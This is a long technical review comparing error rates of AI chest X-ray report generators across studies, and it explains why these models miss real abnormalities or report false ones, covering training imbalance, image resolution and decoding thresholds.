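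CT is a strict standard for judging X-ray reports, especially for nodules and masses, the round spots that may be tumours. The CT readers counted nodules from 4 mm upwards, and an X-ray rarely shows one that small. This helps explain why the radiologists reported a nodule or mass in only 23 of the 112 patients who had one. It doesn't explain why the models differed on the same patients, with AIRead reporting 41, MedGemma 30 and Lingshu one. AIRead and MedGemma, which had the highest counts, also had the most false alarms, 46 and 63, against 11 for the radiologists.

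Error rates differ partly because some models report a finding on weaker evidence, which catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The models also differ in how well they distinguish patients who have a finding from those who don't. AIRead and MedGemma found almost the same share of lung opacities, but MedGemma reported an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 65 for AIRead. For effusion, MedVersa had higher sensitivity and higher specificity than MAIRA-2.

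Another difficulty is that the study measures what a report mentions, and radiologists can mention much less than they see. Every model reported at least two-thirds of the enlarged hearts, but the radiologists reported only a fifth, probably because they didn't think an enlarged heart was worth mentioning in a five-word report about a patient with fever.

No source did well on some of the rarer and more dangerous conditions. Seven patients had an aortic aneurysm, a widening of the body's main artery that can rupture. AIRead reported two of the aneurysms, and no other source reported any. Of 59 patients with fluid around the heart, MedGemma identified three and the other sources identified none.

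### How many positive reports are right?

In Seoul, 42% of the patients had an effusion. MedGemma found the effusion in 145 of these 202 patients and wrongly reported one in 69 others, so 68% of its 214 positive reports were right. These results can be used to estimate how far a doctor could trust a model's positive reports where effusions are rarer.

If MedGemma reads 1,000 X-rays in a setting where only 5% of patients have an effusion, it finds about 36 of the 50 effusions at the same sensitivity of 71.8%. At the same specificity of 75.0%, it wrongly reports an effusion in about 238 of the other 950 patients. Only 36 of its 274 positive reports, or 13%, are right. The same calculation for the other sources gives the following results.

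| Source | Positive reports that were right in Seoul | Positive reports that would be right at 5% | False alarms per 1,000 patients at 5% | Missed effusions per 1,000 patients at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 93% | 47% | 24 | 28 |
| MedVersa | 92% | 47% | 28 | 26 |
| AIRead | 86% | 31% | 76 | 16 |
| MAIRA-2 | 79% | 21% | 83 | 28 |
| MedGemma | 68% | 13% | 238 | 14 |
| Lingshu | 61% | 10% | 93 | 39 |

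MedVersa got mediocre ratings from the readers but matches the radiologists here. It would raise 28 false alarms, compared with 238 for MedGemma, but would miss 26 effusions, compared with 14. The better model depends on whether a radiologist checks every draft. The radiologist can delete a false effusion, and a missed one is a problem only if the radiologist misses it too.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, but they probably wouldn't. Healthier patients have fewer abnormalities that could be mistaken for an effusion, so specificity would probably rise. Their effusions might also be smaller and harder to see. The figures at 5% are best read as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

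### Twenty-four models on films from 67 institutions

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison, a public competition that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The results appeared at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026. The researchers ran 24 models on 10,000 examinations from 67 medical institutions in the United States. The test set was private, so the developers are unlikely to have trained on it. The error rates come from FineRadScore, in which a language model goes through each generated report line by line, writes the corrections needed to match the radiologist's report, and grades how serious each one is.

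The models did far better on normal X-rays than on abnormal ones, where even the leading models made at least one significant error in more than half of their reports. On normal examinations, 91.95% of MAIRA-2's reports and 89.01% of MedVersa's were free of significant errors. On abnormal examinations, MedVersa had the best result at 43.32%, followed by CXRMate-ED at 43.05% and MAIRA-2 at 41.98%. Under a stricter criterion, which also counts lesser errors that the competition classed as actionable, MedVersa's share of error-free reports on abnormal examinations fell to 11.70%, and CXRMate-ED had the highest share of the three at 13.00%.

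The high scores on normal films are weak evidence of a model's ability on their own, because a fixed "normal chest" template would score at least as well. The reports on normal films do show the rate of false findings, since there was no abnormality to miss. For MAIRA-2, about 8% of these reports contained a significant error, and most of those errors must have been false findings.

Results also varied between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models separately at 30 of the sites. MedVersa came first at several and 17th, 19th and 20th at others. CXRMate came first at three sites and 21st at another. MAIRA-2 was steadier, ranking first at eight sites and rarely below sixth. These changes in rank exaggerate the differences in performance. On the overall score, 19 of the 24 models lay between 0.450 and 0.475, so a small change in score could move a model many places. Jeong and colleagues'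 work on reference reports also suggests that some of the variation reflects how each hospital's radiologists write. Even so, a hospital can't assume that the top model in a national ranking will be the best for its own patients.

Many of the reference reports mention changes since an earlier film, but the competition didn't consistently supply those earlier films. The 43% therefore probably underestimates what the same models could do with full information. It also covers only models released by early 2025.

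Neither of the two headline rates separates missed findings from false ones. Corbière and colleagues counted them separately for the mostly healthy patients of IU-Xray and found that the models' reports left out findings more often than they added false ones. MAIRA-2 left out an average of 0.28 significant findings per report and added 0.09, and the smaller Lingshu left out 0.33 and added 0.07. CheXOne's errors were more evenly split, at 0.26 and 0.18.

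### Reader studies of AIRead's relatives

Soombit.ai's technology has been tested in more reader studies than most. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested a model that Lim and colleagues describe as an early version of AIRead. The developers had trained it on 8.8 million pairs of X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. The test set held 2,145 X-rays, some from public collections and some that the team had kept out of training. The model reported 181 of the 190 pneumothoraces that radiologists had annotated (95.3%) and 138 of the 149 cases of subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin (92.6%).

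Four radiologists then said whether they would sign each report without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2023. They ranked the model's report first in 60.0% of cases. In one case, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, the model spotted a broken collarbone that the radiologist's report didn't mention, but in the same report suggested a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw. It also referred to a CT scan it had not been given.

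A second study in the same journal, *Radiology*, tested KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital asked seven chest radiologists to judge reports on X-rays from three clinical settings, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. When minor edits were allowed, the readers accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists', a difference that could be due to chance. When no edits were allowed, they accepted more of the radiologists' reports. For detecting X-rays with abnormalities that needed follow-up, the model's reports had higher sensitivity than the radiologists' (81.2% against 59.4%) but lower specificity (81% against 93.6%). Most of the seven readers said the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

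All three studies asked how many reports the readers would accept exactly as written.

| System | Patients | Generated reports accepted unchanged | Radiologists' reports accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of AIRead | Public collections and held-out films | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| KARA-CXR | Three clinical settings | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| AIRead, version 0.2.5 | Emergency patients in Seoul | 58.2% | 43.5% |

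The generated reports did better than the radiologists' reports only in the last study, although the generated reports' acceptance rate there was the lowest of the three. Stricter readers or harder cases in Seoul would probably have lowered both acceptance rates by similar amounts, but the radiologists' rate fell much further. AIRead's lead in that emergency department therefore seems to come more from weak original reports than from unusually good generated ones, and it may not hold in departments where radiologists have more time and write longer reports.

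### MAIRA-X and CPVB-RG

The lowest error rates come from a system that its developers trained and tested within one hospital group. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built from MAIRA-2 and trained on 3.1 million Mayo examinations from 806,000 patients. Unlike the models in Seoul, it can use earlier films and a lateral view, and it reports the position of catheters and tubes.

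Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 patients without knowing whether a person or the model had written them, and three radiologists judged each report. Half of the patients resembled the mix that the clinic expects to see. The other half had catheters or tubes, with the rarer kinds and positions over-represented.

| Share of reports | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
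| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one faulty sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The model does worse mostly because of omissions, as with the models on IU-Xray. The gap of 1.6 percentage points in critical errors is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The three most senior readers later reviewed every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority. This lowered the rates to 1.2% for the original reports and 3.1% for MAIRA-X, but it raised the ratio of MAIRA-X's rate to that of the original reports from about one and a half to more than two and a half.

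Sharma and colleagues present these figures as a large improvement on Flamingo-CXR, a Google system whose reports contained a critical error in 18% of cases in an earlier study. They acknowledge that the two studies used different patients and readers. Their results also don't show how MAIRA-X would do in an unfamiliar hospital. They tested it on Mayo patients and on MIMIC-CXR, and trained it further on MIMIC-CXR reports before the second of these tests. A system can do worse without such training. On the Mayo data, MAIRA-2 scored at least ten percentage points below MAIRA-X on several measures of clinical content, even though its own training data came from several institutions.

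*CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller test of a system from Durham University in England that compares the current film with an earlier one. One radiologist assessed the system's reports on 135 cases, and two others reviewed the assessments.

| Verdict | Share of 135 reports |
|---|---|
| Completely correct | 60.7% |
| Correct apart from minor omissions | 28.9% |
| Mixed, with wrong statements or important omissions | 5.93% |
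| Completely incorrect | 4.44% |

The last two rows total 14 reports. The team chose the cases to cover 14 kinds of observation, so the sample doesn't reflect how often each occurs in practice. The readers didn't rate radiologists' reports, so we can't tell how many of the 39% of generated reports that fell short would have been better had a person written them. In Seoul, readers did assess the original reports, which did worse than one might expect.

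### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have mostly done worse than specialised ones. GPT-4Vision did poorly in Hong's earlier study and finished 22nd of 24 in the competition on the 67 institutions' films. A 2026 reader study by Hong in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, with radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital, included Google's Gemini 2.5. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. They have an interest in the results because they work for Harrison.ai, the company that developed the winning model.

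Every reader in that study preferred Harrison.Rad 1, a model specialised in radiology, and chose its reports between 39.2% and 66.5% of the time. Readers chose Gemini 2.5 least, in 5.7% to 9.4% of cases. Yet Gemini was second best on hallucination:

| Model | Reports with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | 53.8% |

Hong uses the word for mentions of something that the model never received, such as an earlier film, according to *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The definition in the Seoul study is similar, and so is its rate for MAIRA-2, 17.4% compared with 19.3% in Hong's study. Hong told RSNA that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67% across four models, and estimated that 15–20% of all generated reports contain an unsupported statement.

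In a separate evaluation, Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology had 113 participants judge reports on 117 cases. The participants rated Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 79.6%.

Harrison.ai tested its newer model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Only Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed a simulation of part of the British radiologists' qualifying examination, and it scored highest on the company's main measure of chest report quality. Harrison.ai ran these tests itself and used an automatic scoring method it had designed. The tests don't measure the share of reports in which a radiologist would find a serious error, so there is still no figure for the newest general-purpose models comparable to the 5.3% to 43.0% from Seoul.

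### Why the rates differ so much

The mix of patients alone can more than double a model's error rate. On the 67 institutions' films, MedVersa's reports were free of significant errors in 89.01% of normal examinations and 43.32% of abnormal ones. If four out of five patients in a clinic have a normal film, these figures imply a significant error in about 20% of reports. If only one in five does, as might happen on a hospital ward, the rate would be about 48%.

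Automatic scores also differ between datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that MedVersa's average GREEN score was 0.631 on IU-Xray and 0.374 on MIMIC-CXR, where patients are sicker and the reports more detailed. In *TransXplainRRG*, Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) report a similar drop for their own system, from 0.605 to 0.327.

Error rates also depend on what is counted. In the Mayo study, readers accepted 97.4% of MAIRA-X's sentences, but because a report has many sentences, 20.6% of the same reports needed some change, and 4.6% contained a critical error. Wang and Li's rates, by contrast, count any false or missed finding on their list, however minor.

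Sensitivity depends on how the researchers decided who had the disease. The early version of AIRead found 95.3% of the 190 pneumothoraces that radiologists had marked on X-rays. A pneumothorax that nobody could see on the film wasn't counted, so missing it didn't lower the model's sensitivity. CT can reveal those cases, and when it was used as the reference for the Seoul patients, the later version found seven of nine. Cases in routine practice can be harder still. The prospective study *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* was mainly about radiologists who edited drafts, but it also used a model to look for clinically significant, unexpected pneumothoraces. Among 97,651 examinations, the model's sensitivity was 72.7% and its specificity was 99.9%.

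Disagreement among readers is the largest source of uncertainty that developers cannot remove. In the Mayo study, 82% of the faulty or missing sentences were flagged by only one of the three people who read the report. In one case, the model wrote that the tip of a new catheter lay in a vein near the armpit. The first radiologist changed the location to a different vein and called the mistake critical. The second kept the location and added a minor remark about the edge of the image. The third changed nothing. Whether this report counts as dangerous or acceptable depends on whether the analysis uses the one critical rating or the majority's judgment.

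In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, which evaluated Flamingo-CXR, the panel's preferences also varied widely between radiologists and between clinical settings. Studies can reduce this problem by having the same readers judge both generated reports and radiologists' reports under the same conditions. A strict reader marks down both, so the difference between their error rates depends less on who is on the panel than either error rate does. Some studies also show readers the two reports side by side. Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues, who develop the CXRMate models, chose a blinded comparison of this kind for their evaluation in Brisbane.

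## Why do the models miss abnormalities that are there?

On IU-Xray, generated reports left out abnormalities more often than they added false ones. The image encoder may fail to capture an abnormality, which leaves the language model with nothing to describe. Or the encoder may capture it, perhaps faintly, and the language model still describes normal findings. A developer can make a model report faint findings more readily, but that won't recover findings the encoder missed.

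### An error analysis of ASaRG

*Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (Jonske, Seibold and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of ASaRG, a report generator trained on MIMIC-CXR. ASaRG extends LLaVA, a general-purpose vision-language model, with outlines of organs, tubes and diseased areas. False negatives averaged 13.6% and false positives 6.7%, and generated reports contained on average 0.96 fewer pathologies than the reference reports. Plain LLaVA, trained on the same reports, had almost the same imbalance (13.8% false negatives and 6.2% false positives).

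ASaRG recovered only 36% to 40% of the positive CheXbert labels, depending on how long it trained, so it missed well over half of them. The 13.6% is much lower, presumably because it is a share of all the label decisions, most of which concern abnormalities that the patient doesn't have.

ASaRG reported too few pathologies in 45% of cases where the reference had exactly one, and in 69% of cases where it had more than one. The higher rate could arise even if reporting one pathology didn't make the model more likely to miss another. A model that independently missed each pathology with a 45% probability, and never added a false one, would report too few in 45% of cases with one pathology and in 70% of cases with two (1 − 0.55²).

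The reference reports and the label extractor both add error to these figures. Some "missed" findings came from a view that the model hadn't received. In rare cases the model's report was correct, but the extractor didn't recognise the finding because the wording was so unusual. Both problems inflate the number of false negatives, while abnormalities that the radiologist saw but didn't mention inflate the number of false positives. The two-to-one ratio is therefore approximate.

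### Normal sentences and rare findings

Much of the text that models are trained on describes healthy anatomy. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, used language models to list the findings in the MIMIC-CXR training reports. For 22% of the 172,820 frontal images, the findings section stated no abnormality. Ten of the 3,156 finding names, led by atelectasis, opacity and pleural effusion, made up half of the 556,125 findings, while 2,453 names occurred fewer than ten times each.

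Pneumothorax isn't among the 20 most common names, so the reports describe one as present or possible on fewer than 4% of the images. But "No pneumothorax" is a stock phrase. Suppose that every report mentions pneumothorax and 4% describe it as present. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 0.96 gets a penalty of 0.04 in most reports and 3.2 in the rest, an average of 0.17. Learning to recognise a pneumothorax perfectly could lower the average penalty at this word by only 0.17, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn it.

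Changing the training penalty can reduce missed abnormalities. *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added a second penalty for errors in sentences that describe an abnormality, and made it larger for rarer abnormalities. Recall on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.421 to 0.501, while precision fell only from 0.523 to 0.506. The image encoder was frozen during training, so it had already captured enough to support many of the extra findings. Compared with giving every abnormality the same weight, the larger weights for rare findings more than doubled the F1 for scarce labels such as consolidation, while the F1 for common ones such as cardiomegaly changed little or fell slightly.

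Models probably miss the rarest findings mainly because the training data contain too few examples of them. Seibold and colleagues looked separately at 361 finding names that had fewer than 1,000 mentions in the training reports and that together account for 13% of the findings in the test reports. A conventional report generator recovered 3.6% of these rare findings, and a classifier, which lists findings without writing text, recovered 2.6%. The researchers' own system, CheXTR, which predicts a list of findings and then writes the report from it, did best at 5.3%. The classifier and CheXTR used cut-offs chosen for the best overall score, so lower cut-offs might have recovered a few more rare findings but produced more false alarms.

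### Small findings on shrunken images

Most report generators shrink the film before they encode it. ASaRG's main encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, and CheXTR's takes 518 by 518. Both cut the image into patches 14 pixels wide. If the film covers 40 cm, one pixel at the larger size spans 0.8 mm and one patch about 11 mm. A 4 mm nodule is then about five pixels wide and can fit inside a single patch. At the smaller size, it is three or four pixels wide. The fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung can be thinner than one pixel.

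Published examples show that models miss faint findings. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes a generator that missed mild atelectasis at the base of the lung, and *RadJEPA* (2026) describes one that missed a slightly blunted corner of the pleural space, an early sign of effusion. It is harder to show that shrinking the image caused such misses.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, come closest to testing whether models miss abnormalities because the images are shrunk. They asked five models yes-or-no questions about X-rays, including 432 on which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax. MedGemma found 39.6% of the smallest third of pneumothoraces, 46.5% of the middle third and 54.9% of the largest third. Lingshu showed no such trend, finding 84.7%, 90.3% and 83.3% of the same groups. A large pneumothorax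 is easier to find at any resolution, so MedGemma's trend doesn't prove that shrinking the images caused its misses.

Kale and Bajwa also compared images of 512 and 1,024 pixels directly. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none of 100 pneumothoraces at either size. These models had found none of the 432 either, so the test can't show whether sharper images would help a model that detects some cases. Udomlapsakul, Pengpun and colleagues (2024), in *SICAR at RRG2024*, gave their generator image features at several scales and got no gain. After the same amount of training, RadGraph F1 was 21.9 with the extra scales and 22.9 without them, on a scale of 0 to 100. The team suspects that its encoder, which was trained on general photographs rather than X-rays, couldn't use the finer detail. Shrinking an image destroys some information, but these experiments don't show how many misses that causes.

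### What the training reports leave out

Radiologists don't mention everything they see, as the unreported enlarged hearts in CheXpert showed. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) identifies this as a limit on what a model can learn, because the reports may omit visible findings that the radiologist judged irrelevant for the patient. If radiologists mention a finding on only 40% of the films that show it, a model that imitates them perfectly will give it a 40% probability on those films, and a program that always writes the most likely sentence will never mention it.

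Other missed abnormalities were visible only in a view that the model didn't receive. A radiologist with a frontal and a lateral film writes one report about both, and the usual training procedure pairs that report with each image separately. The model learns to connect a normal-looking frontal film with an effusion that was visible only from the side. When researchers test it on the frontal film alone, they count that effusion as a miss.

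Missing views seem to be only a small part of why models miss abnormalities. In Seibold and colleagues' test set, 1,216 of the 2,346 examinations had more than one image, and giving CheXTR all the images instead of one raised its F1 on those only from 0.456 to 0.467. MAIRA-2 and CheXagent-2, which can read two images, did not consistently improve when given a second. Gu and colleagues got a somewhat larger gain, raising recall from 0.398 to 0.421, by correcting wrong view labels and adding lateral films. However, current models may be poor at combining views, in which case these experiments underestimate how much information the lateral film contains.

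Some abnormalities, such as small nodules, barely show on a frontal film, and a film that is too dark or too light can make them even harder to see. Training on ordinary reports makes this worse, because a radiologist who couldn't see a nodule reports that part of the lung as clear, and the model learns to do the same.

### How doubt becomes silence

Most developers have the program pick the most probable word at each step, which is called greedy decoding. The resulting report doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose a model gives a small effusion a probability of 35% on each of 1,000 films and is well calibrated, so that 350 of these patients really have an effusion. "No effusion" is more likely on every film, so the program writes it 1,000 times and misses all 350 effusions, even though the model estimated the risk correctly.

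The table compares this with two other rules. It assumes that a missed effusion costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

| Rule | Effusions found | Effusions missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the likelier statement | 0 | 350 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Choose at random, with a 35% chance of "effusion" | about 122 | about 228 | about 228 | about 2,500 |
| Report an effusion on every film | 350 | 0 | 650 | 650 |

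The best rule follows from comparing the two expected costs. If the probability of an effusion is p and a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm, silence costs p × c on average and reporting costs 1 − p. Reporting is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (c = 10), a model should report an abnormality when its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. Greedy decoding between a yes and a no switches at one half, which is the right threshold only if the two errors are equally bad. The factor of ten is a judgement about patients and workload, and a hospital whose radiologists already delete many false findings might choose a lower factor.

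Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026), in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, apply the same rule during training. Their model answers yes or no for each finding before it writes the report, and the training program multiplies the penalty on positive answers by c. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives "yes" the probability

q = c × p / (c × p + 1 − p)

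For p = 0.35 and c = 10, q is 0.84, so greedy decoding now writes "yes".

In free text, the threshold for reporting an abnormality can be even higher than one half. An effusion can appear as "small left effusion", "trace pleural fluid" or "blunting of the left costophrenic angle", while its absence has one or two standard wordings. If the model gives an effusion a probability of 60% but splits that evenly over three wordings, "no pleural effusion" at 40% is still the most likely sentence. Sentence order adds to the difficulty because, as Seibold and colleagues point out, ordinary training treats a correct finding as an error if the radiologist mentioned a different one first.

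Some evidence suggests that a cut-off of 0.5 is too high in practice. Seibold and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.25 gave CheXTR the best F1 on validation images. If CheXTR's scores are calibrated, using that cut-off amounts to treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm.

### Did the encoder capture the finding?

If report generators missed abnormalities only because of where the threshold was set, a classifier using the same encoder should do much better. Seibold and colleagues built a classifier and a report generator on RAD-DINO, an encoder specialised in chest X-rays, and trained both on the same images. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.480 for the findings in the reference reports. The generator's reports, converted back into lists of findings, reached 0.364, which was lower than the 0.413 reached by a program that copied the findings shared by the most similar training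 images.

The encoder therefore held information that the generated reports left out. But the comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers fitted its cut-offs on validation images while the generator used greedy decoding, and the program that read the generated reports made some mistakes. An F1 of 0.480 is also still low, so a better threshold alone would leave most of the errors. Wording is a smaller problem. When the researchers gave CheXTR's language model the radiologist's findings instead of the predicted ones, the CheXbert F1 of its reports rose from 0.606 to 0.825.

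Lee, Janizek and Hong measured how much a report generator loses by reporting findings too rarely and how much by reporting them in the wrong patients, although they used chest CT rather than X-rays. They trained an ordinary report generator and a classifier that received the same image vectors as the generator's language model. The generated reports had an average F1 of 0.39 over 18 findings. When the classifier had to report each finding in exactly as many scans as the generator had, its F1 was 0.48, so it picked the right patients more often. When it could report findings more often, using thresholds fitted on other patients, its F1 rose to 0.60. Of the total gap of 0.21 between the generator and the classifier, about 0.13 came from reporting too rarely and 0.08 from reporting the wrong patients. In one scan, the classifier detected lung nodules and calcified arteries, while the generated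 report described a normal chest.

Better encoders also help. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026), which also concerns chest CT, starts from an older generator with a frozen encoder. A new system that used classifiers on the same encoder to decide what to report raised the label F1 from 0.24 to 0.42, and a stronger encoder raised it to 0.60. *RadJEPA* tested a new X-ray encoder in four vision-language models. The reports recovered more clinical entities, but how well they conveyed disease labels still depended on the language model.

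Kale and Bajwa examined the two models that found no pneumothorax at all. On a balanced set of 864 X-rays from a public American collection, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of only 2.6% when a pneumothorax was present. A threshold of 9% would still miss most of these cases. The model's scores ranked a patient with a pneumothorax above one without only 58.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so no threshold could have made it a good detector. The figure was 84.1% for Lingshu and 79.5% for MedGemma, and for these models a lower threshold could recover many cases with a tolerable number of false alarms.

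The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers inside each language model at the moment of its answer, using the films with outlined pneumothoraces. The probe ranked patients correctly 72% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 75% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 85% for Lingshu and 89% for MedGemma. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding but suppress it at the output. However, the probe may have relied partly on chest drains, which doctors often use to treat a pneumothorax. On the first set of films, it did much worse when the researchers removed the patients with drains. The outlines confirm that the pneumothorax was there, but the probe could still have used the drain as well. The results are better explained by a weak internal signal that the model doesn't use in its answer than by a complete failure to detect the pneumothorax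 or a badly placed threshold.

Changing the prompt can shift a model's threshold for reporting an abnormality without improving its ability to detect one. HuatuoGPT-Vision found one of 432 nodules when asked the ordinary question. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer, it found 79.2%, but false alarms rose by almost as much.

The results for Lingshu suggest that report writing itself causes some misses. When Kale and Bajwa asked directly about pneumothorax, Lingshu found 67% of the cases in the first set and correctly answered "no" for 86% of the other patients. In Seoul, its free-text reports mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces. The two tests used different patients and standards of truth, and nine cases are few, but a model asked to write a report can leave out pneumothorax, while one asked about it directly has to answer.

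## Why do the models report abnormalities that are not there?

A report generator can add a false finding because it misreads the film or because the words it has already written make the finding likely. Misreadings often have a simple cause. For example, a bedside film magnifies the heart, which can then look enlarged. Developers also accept more false findings when they make a model report fainter signs so that it misses fewer abnormalities. The influence of earlier words is harder to see, and it arises because a language model chooses each word partly from the words before it.

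### How one finding leads to another

Suppose a film shows a slightly prominent heart and slightly blurred vessels. Judging by the image alone, the model puts the odds of pulmonary oedema at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Before it gets to the lungs, it writes "cardiomegaly". The two findings often occur together, because a failing heart tends to enlarge and fluid then leaks into the lungs. Suppose that radiologists wrote "cardiomegaly" six times as often in training reports with oedema as in those without it. Having written the word, the model multiplies the odds by six:

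odds of oedema after "cardiomegaly" = 1/4 × 6 = 6/4

Odds of 6 to 4 are a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding would have produced "no oedema" before the model wrote "cardiomegaly", but now it produces "oedema", with no new evidence from the image.

Such an update isn't always a mistake. A radiologist who is sure that the heart is enlarged has good reason to look at hazy lungs with more suspicion. But the model treats "cardiomegaly" as settled once it has written the word, however doubtful the finding was. Suppose the image made an enlarged heart only 55% likely. Patients who have both conditions can't outnumber those who have oedema, so if 20% of patients with such a film have oedema and 55% have an enlarged heart, at most 20/55, or 36%, of those with an enlarged heart have oedema. The model arrived at 60% because it applied a ratio learned from all reports to a film for which that ratio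 was too high. (A real network doesn't multiply explicit odds, but training it to predict the next word rewards this kind of behaviour.)

The effect can grow as the report gets longer. The model receives the same image vectors at every word while the text grows, so it relies more on its own words and less on the image. One early mistake can then lead to several others.

Earlier words can also suppress a finding. In an example from *AnchorDiff* (2026), the radiologist had described a clear abnormality, but LLM-RG4, which writes from left to right, produced a string of stock normal phrases and reported that relevant abnormalities were absent. The AnchorDiff model fills in masked words and rewrites those it is less confident about. It had a higher F1 than LLM-RG4 on five of six findings, including pneumothorax and fracture, but a lower one on oedema. The two systems differ in more than the order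 in which they write, so the comparison can't show how much the order matters. Other developers try to weaken the influence of earlier text by decoding each category of finding separately or by steering the model's internal features.

### Statements that no film could support

Unsupported statements are mostly copied from the way radiologists write when they know more than the image shows. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) gives a made-up example report containing the words "These findings were communicated to Dr." The model is given only the image, but training still penalises it for failing to predict that sentence. It can reduce the penalty only by learning how often radiologists write such sentences and for what kinds of image.

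Suppose that radiologists compare the film with an earlier one in 40% of all reports, but in 80% of reports on bedside films that show a breathing tube, because those patients have X-rays so often. A model that can recognise the tube minimises its training loss by giving a comparison a probability of 80% on these films. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, then adds a comparison to every one of these reports, including the report on a patient's first film. The comparison will use the most common wording, such as "no significant change", because the image doesn't show what the earlier film looked like.

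It is less clear whether the measurements in generated reports are invented. A radiologist who writes that the tip of a breathing tube is 4 cm above the point where the windpipe divides has measured it on a screen with a known scale. Most report generators receive a resized image without that scale. They can estimate the distance from the size of the surrounding anatomy or produce a number that is common in reports, and the text looks equally precise either way.

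Whether a model mentions a phone call depends on the text it has already generated as well as on the image. Radiologists usually call the treating doctor about an urgent finding, so a sentence about a call becomes likely after "large pneumothorax". This may be why MedVersa added such a sentence to its report on the 26-year-old man in Seoul.

A sharper image or a better encoder would not prevent these errors, because the information isn't in the film. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* proposes giving the model the reason for the examination along with the image. Supplying earlier films should help too, but a model that can use them may still write comparisons when it receives no earlier films. MAIRA-2, which can use earlier films, had the highest rate of unsupported statements in Seoul, where it received a single image.

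### False findings on normal films

The broadest count of false findings comes from HalluCXR, a benchmark that Wang and Li published in May 2026. It uses 856 frontal films of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, of which 153 are normal, 212 show one abnormality, 241 show two or three, and 250 show four or more. Six models answered three prompts about each film, producing 15,408 outputs. The first prompt asked for a description of all visible findings, the second asked whether one named finding was present, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the image.

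Five of the six models were general-purpose systems: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, is a biomedical model that doesn't write text. It compares the image with a list of findings and returns those that match well enough. Newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, InternVL3 and Qwen3.5, have since replaced several of the six.

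The reference standard was a list of 12 abnormalities that a labelling program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. A keyword program searched every output for these abnormalities, ignored any described as absent, and compared the rest with the list. Two co-authors trained in clinical informatics checked 250 outputs by hand, and the keyword program's F1 against their verdicts was 0.959. Wang and Li used Gemini to judge the severity and type of each error for every model except GPT-5.1. They acknowledge that it may have judged Gemini 3 Flash, a model from the same family, more favourably.

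On a normal film there is nothing to miss, so any error that the keyword program detects is a false finding.

| Model | Outputs with a false finding, normal films | Outputs with a false or missed finding, all films |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 71.2% |

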